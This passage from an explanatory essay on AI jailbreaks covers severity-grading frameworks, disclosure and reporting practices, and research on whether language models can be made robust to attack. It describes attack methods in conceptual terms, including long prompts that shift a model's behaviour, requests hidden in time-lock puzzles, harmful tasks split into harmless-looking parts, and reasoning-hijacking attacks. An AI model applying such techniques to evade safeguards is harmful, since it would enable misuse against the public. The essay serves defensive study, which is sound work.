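It is unclear whether the baseline should include other jailbroken models. FAR.AI's tests, described earlier, suggest that attackers can get help with cyberattacks from Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro fairly easily. If such models count as available tools, one company's weak safeguards lower the official severity of jailbreaks of every other company's models. Two companies could even release equally capable models in the same week, each with an unreliable filter, and each could argue that jailbreaks of its own model were harmless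 because the other model was available. But if jailbroken models don't count, the scale leaves out tools that real attackers can use. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic used the comparison that was harder for it to pass, stressing that other models found the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

How severe a jailbreak looks also depends on how testers prompt the weaker models. A model can find a flaw more easily when it gets a short file and a hint that something is wrong with it than when it has to search a large program. Generous hints raise the baseline and make a jailbreak look less severe, while careless prompting does the opposite. Anthropic's account of the June tests doesn't include the prompts, so outsiders can't judge how fair the comparison was.

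CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and then rate it for universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion are close to Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which has no equivalent in Anthropic's draft, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single message, for a whole conversation, or for a long task that the model carries out by itself. It would be a useful addition, because an attack on a computer network takes many steps and a jailbreak that fails after one answer would help with few of them.

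### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. The Forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among the partners for its draft. The new framework keeps the structure of Anthropic's draft but changes the names and the scoring, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Kumari and Ferreira, 2026).

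| | Anthropic's draft, July | Forum version 1.0, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How widely it applies | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easy it is to obtain | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Scores | Up to 4 for capability gain | 0 to 3 |
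| Special role of capability gain | Zero ends the grading | Limits how low and how high the rating can go |

The most important change is that capability gain now caps the rating. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that offers very little help can still score points for being public and easy to use. With the cap, jailbreak B from the example above can't outrank jailbreak A so easily, but a mistake in measuring capability gain matters even more. The Forum's version also separates how bad a jailbreak is from how likely people are to use it, and it keeps the moving baseline.

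The Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release. It planned to test this version on a range of jailbreaks and invited public comments until 21 December.

### Should developers grade their own failures?

Developers have a reason to rate jailbreaks of their own models as mild. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that companies advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. The rule that graders may raise a level but not lower it only partly guards against underrating, because the developer still chooses the scores that go into the total.

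Anthropic's discoverability axis also gives developers an incentive to keep jailbreaks secret. A jailbreak can score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and a developer can require confidentiality as a condition of paying for a report. Secrecy reduces the immediate risk, but it doesn't prove that nobody else has found the technique. A developer shouldn't be able to lower a rating just by getting the discoverer to sign a confidentiality agreement.

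Developers should arguably still be involved, because they can run the model without its safeguards, which is the most direct way to measure what a jailbreak makes possible. They also have logs that might show whether anyone is using the jailbreak. A workable compromise would be for developers to supply this evidence and someone else to grade the severity.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* suggests moving the scale to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so the move would reduce the companies' influence over the scale without removing it.

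Resilient Cyber also draws a warning from CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale used to rate software vulnerabilities for nearly two decades, which Anthropic cites as a model. CVSS provides a common vocabulary, but many organisations used its scores alone to decide what to repair first. The scores leave out whether attackers are using a vulnerability and whether the affected computer is important or reachable from the Internet. Research that Resilient Cyber cites found that choosing what to repair by CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on the scores.

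A jailbreak rating could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. According to Kumari, Microsoft also thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences. This objection matters most to businesses that connect models to their own systems. It matters less when a criminal with an ordinary account wants help writing an exploit, because the damage happens on someone else's computer and capability gain is a sensible measure of the model's contribution.

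### Does a cyber scale suit other harms?

Both scales cover only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. Uplift still makes sense for biological weapons, since the concern is what a jailbroken model adds to textbooks and search engines, but it is much harder to measure. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer within minutes, but nobody can safely or legally test instructions for making a dangerous pathogen by following them, so graders have to rely on expert opinion.

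Other parts of the scale fit biology poorly. A high score for capability gain requires output that is useful to experts as well as novices, but in biology the greater danger could be enabling novices to do what once took an expert, because novices far outnumber experts. Breadth is also a weak guide to severity in biology, since a jailbreak that works for only one pathogen is narrow, but that pathogen could still kill a great many people. Graders could raise such a jailbreak's level at their discretion, but a scale that needs correcting in its most serious cases should probably use different axes.

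Uplift can be the wrong measure for abusive content. If a jailbroken model writes threats to a particular person or makes a sexual image of her, the content itself harms her, even if another program could have produced it. Yet the assessment would end at CJS-0 if the capability gain were zero.

Scales that measure output avoid this problem. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs a bug-bounty programme for jailbreaks, uses

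$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,V+0.15\,M+0.3\,R+0.3\,F)$$

- $V$ is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak breaks.
- $M$ is the share of tested models that it breaks.
- $R$ is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it.
- $F$ is how completely the answers supply the prohibited content.

A jailbreak scores 6.95 under JEF if it breaks seven of ten models and models from three of five companies, adapts to two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality. *JEF Framework Expansion*, from the company that developed JEF, added seven scoring attributes for kinds of harm the framework had missed.

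0DIN's formula doesn't account for uplift. Suppose a jailbreak gets every model to reproduce the tutorial example of SQL injection perfectly but works for no other subject. It would score 7 out of 10 on 0DIN's scale and CJS-0 on Anthropic's. 0DIN's score is more useful for judging how badly the safeguards failed, while Anthropic's better reflects how much an attacker gained. A company that deals with both exploits and abuse will probably need both.

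### Reporting a jailbreak

Any severity scale depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the ways to report them are poor. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave leads FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers themselves, so they would also benefit if developers treated people who report them better.

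As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, both run bounty programmes that accept only selected researchers and require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement prevents participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose models have the same weakness.

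Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google thinks these problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Researchers may also worry about breaking the law or losing their accounts, since looking for harmful output violates the companies' terms of use.

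Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reasoning and say that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them, since Anthropic trained its new classifier against Amazon's technique in about two weeks. This suggests that quick fixes are possible at least for narrow techniques, though the classifier also increased false positives.

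After the suspension, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can report the same technique to other companies and can publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic treats cyber reports more openly because of the pressure it faced in June, not because biological jailbreaks are less serious.

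They ask developers for four changes:

- Non-disclosure agreements should protect prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and warn governments and other affected companies at any time.
- Developers should publish the rubric they use to judge severity, and let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover all serious kinds of harm.
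- Companies should regularly share jailbreak data and countermeasures with each other.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics on how long each company takes to respond. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Researchers from several US universities released a tool called FLARE-AI in July 2026 that already sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, although companies don't have to respond.

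A clearinghouse would address the complaints about self-grading and secrecy fairly directly. It would also suit jailbreaks that transfer between models, because one report could reach every company whose models are vulnerable. It would work less well for open-weight models. A short period of secrecy gives a company time to fix the service it runs, but the company can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and users of those copies could learn how to break them once the jailbreak is published. The clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive target for theft.

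## Can a language model be made immune to jailbreaks?

People who plan how to grade and report jailbreaks assume that more will be found. Anthropic expects this too, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust. Some researchers have tried to prove that it is impossible. Their proofs rule out less than their papers' titles suggest, but they show which safeguards can't be perfect.

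### A rare behaviour and a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone has written a prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt $s$ then changes the two weights by Bayes' rule:

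$$\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the bookshop's assistant is a mixture of two components, a discreet one and an indiscreet one that gives away endings. An attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as likely to come from the indiscreet component as from the discreet one. The table shows how the indiscreet component's weight changes with the number of sentences.

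| Sentences | Starting weight of one in a million | Starting weight of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 12 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only three more sentences. Wolf and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. They give each text a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and assume that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$. Some prompt of about

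$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\Big)$$

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, for any $\epsilon$ the attacker likes. The number $\beta$ is the least evidence that a sentence from the bad component provides on average, which is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, in the example. A developer who samples 1,000 answers and releases only the best-behaved one adds $(\ln 1000)/\beta$ to the length, which is again three sentences.

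Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes, then gave the original model longer and longer passages written by the copy. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, as their estimates implied, and the original's default safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for the bad component, and getting a model to sound disagreeable is very different from getting it to give correct instructions for a weapon.

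### Which assumptions could fail?

The theorem applies only to models with a bad component that keeps a fixed starting weight, stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good component however long the text gets. It is sometimes summarised as a proof that a prompt can trigger any behaviour that has a non-zero probability, which is too strong. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and each sentence it writes has a one-in-a-billion chance of being forbidden, no prompt can raise that chance. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because two forbidden sentences in a row have a probability of one in a billion billion, so no persistently bad component exists.

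Real models presumably lie between the imagined model and the mixture. Wolf and colleagues know of no natural way to extract the components from a real model, so nobody can check this directly.

The mixture also treats a prompt as text that the model might have written itself. But a chat model receives markers showing who wrote what, so it could in principle learn not to behave badly just because a user does. Many-shot jailbreaking suggests that models haven't learned this well. The theorem covers only the next sentence from a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't account for filters that block the sentence or a provider that suspends the user.

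In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) added filters to a range of open and commercial models. Harmful output fell as the filters used more computation, then levelled off above zero. But they used a keyword rule to identify harmful output, and such a rule can keep the measured level above zero just by flagging harmless answers.

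### Can a filter judge by meaning?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge what a text means. For computer programs, they rely on Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

No filter can always tell whether a program will ever erase a user's files, because such a filter could also be used to tell whether any program finishes. To test a program, someone could write a new one that runs it in isolation and then erases the files. The new program would erase the files only if the original finished, so the filter's answer would settle whether it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question in every case.

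This rules out a filter that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people request, or one that blocks everything it can't verify and so refuses a lot of harmless code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though they point to malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard.

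Glukhov and colleagues make another argument, about filters that read only the model's output. If a user and a model can agree on a code, any innocent sentence might stand for a prohibited one, so a filter that had to block every possible encoding would have to block everything. The argument assumes that the filter treats the mere possibility of a code as a violation, which no provider would do. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't hold for a filter that also reads the prompt, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

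*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect some harmful requests. An attacker can hide a request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to solve. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and complies, but the filter can't distinguish the puzzle from a harmless prompt.

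The proof constructs a model that behaves this way. Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. They cite a flaw that looked like a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million from Ethereum contracts. The result only shows that such models can exist. It applies to filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't cover probes that read the model's activations after it has started solving the puzzle.

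### Harm assembled from permitted parts

Even a perfect filter would not stop a user from combining permitted answers into something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its functions can each be harmless on their own. Backup programs, for example, also encrypt files. A user can request each function in a separate conversation and then combine them. Every answer complies with the policy, so none is a jailbreak in the usual sense.

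An attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests has to know how to combine the answers, which limits the danger. For example, an attacker could get a model to print a prohibited text one letter at a time, but only if they already knew the text. The risk is greatest when the parts are hard to produce but easy to combine. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who got remote jobs under false identities by asking a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also request.

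A provider can look for such patterns across conversations, but only if it can link requests to the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that this defence needs reliable identity checks or a similar source of evidence. Blocking the individual parts would also block honest users. For this reason, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up to Glukhov and colleagues' paper, treats some loss of usefulness as inevitable.

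### What a decade of work on images achieved

Image classifiers should be easier to protect than language models, because researchers can define exactly which changes the attacker may make. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary classifiers label nearly every unaltered image correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used adversarial training with a very large amount of computation and set a record of about 74% robust accuracy at $\epsilon=8/255$. It projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fitted its original label.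 The highest achievable accuracy may therefore be close to 90%.

Protection is even weaker on larger images. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists an adversarially trained model that labels 78.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly but only 62.1% under attack, even though the attack was allowed only half as large a change. It also finds that adversarially trained models are substantially less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same design.

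Training against stronger attacks doesn't solve the problem. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 image classifier was trained against attacks that could change each image more. Its accuracy under attack rose by 0.2 percentage points, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 4.5 points.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a better attack may appear. Certified defences do. The best known, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability $p>0.5$, no change smaller than

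$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is 0.64. If the attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical image, each value moves by less than half of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

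Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced this certificate in 2019. They guaranteed correct labels for 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes up to size 0.5, using a model that labelled 67% of unaltered photographs correctly. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the guaranteed share to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. Adaptive attacks can't break these guarantees, but they don't cover changes such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign.

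### Why certificates for text are narrow

A certificate needs a precise list of permitted changes. For text, researchers have chosen lists that a program can check. Jia and colleagues (2019) certified classifiers against swapping words for listed near-synonyms. On film reviews, classifiers trained with their method were 75% accurate under the worst allowed swaps, compared with 8% for classifiers trained the ordinary way.

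Kumar and colleagues (2023) designed erase-and-check, a certificate specifically for jailbreaks. A safety filter examines the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of these shortened versions is the original request. A filter that blocks the original request will therefore also block the attack, whatever the suffix contains.

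This needs 21 checks. If the attacker can instead insert up to three tokens anywhere in a message that ends up 100 tokens long, the filter has to check 166,751 versions. Each check also gives the filter another chance to block a harmless message by mistake.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when the attacker rewrites the request as a story or a persuasive appeal, because erasing tokens then doesn't recover a request that the filter is known to block. A certificate against every rewording would need a formal definition of "the same meaning", which nobody has. Certificates therefore protect well against optimised suffixes but hardly at all against the readable jailbreaks that work best on current models.

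### Does more reasoning help?

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In most of their tests, attacks succeeded less often the longer the models reasoned, and in many cases they almost never succeeded. The researchers hadn't trained the models against those attacks.

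The main exception, and the most important one here, was requests that the policy didn't clearly allow or forbid. Attackers could still find wordings of these that worked after long reasoning. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, such as ignoring instructions inside a web page, but it can't settle a question that the policy leaves open. The researchers also found attacks that made a model reason less, or reason about something irrelevant.

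Other results are mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open-weight models more robust, but made them less robust if the attacker had access to the reasoning text. A longer text has more places for something harmful to appear. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* tested GPT-5-mini and found no reliable benefit from more reasoning effort. Its attack, which Mia and colleagues classify as a planning and reasoning attack, uses a long stretch of harmless reasoning to weaken the refusal that should follow.

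Extra reasoning makes many attacks harder but not impossible. It also makes every answer slower and more expensive, including answers to harmless requests.

### Removing the dangerous knowledge

In Wolf and colleagues' terms, filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data removes the bad component instead of making it rarer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

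The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Refusal training can be undone with far less fine-tuning, so filtering is a big improvement for open-weight models.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous material supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. They were also very small by current standards, and a larger model might be better at inferring the missing facts.

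Filtering out knowledge prevents some harms better than others. Building a weapon may depend on a few specialised facts that most users never need. Finding flaws in software depends on understanding software, which a developer can't remove from a model that people buy to write code. Insults and threats need hardly any special knowledge, so filtering does little to prevent them.

### Immune or secure enough?

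A practical defence doesn't have to be perfect. It has to make an attack cost more than the result is worth to the attacker. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and works with probability $p$, and leads with probability $b$ to a ban, after which a new account costs $a$. The average cost of a first success is

$$\frac{c+ab}{p}$$

In an invented example, each attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 succeeds, so an attacker pays $1,000 on average for a success. If one attempt in ten leads to a ban and a new verified account costs $200, the average rises to $21,000, although the model is no harder to jailbreak. Quick fixes also help, because they shorten the time a working jailbreak stays useful.

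In its 12 June statement on Fable 5, Anthropic says it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and stop the successful ones through monitoring. It keeps customer data for 30 days to do this, which it admits harms its relations with customers. It expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

The company and the theorists agree that a language model can't be made immune to jailbreaks, at least for now. They also agree on some remedies, since Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. Ball and colleagues disagree more with the company, concluding that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that the model's own judgement has to be sound. A provider can accept their proof and still run filters, because real attackers so far haven't needed time-lock puzzles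 and the filters stop many of them.

The harder disagreement is about whether it is enough to make jailbreaks take more effort. Timm and colleagues, who found that the effort required varies greatly between models, point out that an attacker who fails with one model can try another, so one company's strong safeguards protect the public only from misuse of abilities that less protected models lack. A model may also seem hard to jailbreak because its testers did not search well enough for attacks, as happened with many published defences that reported low attack success rates.

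The answer also depends on the harm. A company can tolerate an occasional insult, and a criminal who wants money will probably give up when a jailbreak costs more than it earns. Someone who wants to cause mass deaths may not care what it costs, and even one success could be unacceptable. Testing can't easily show that a model is safe enough in that case. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million succeeds.
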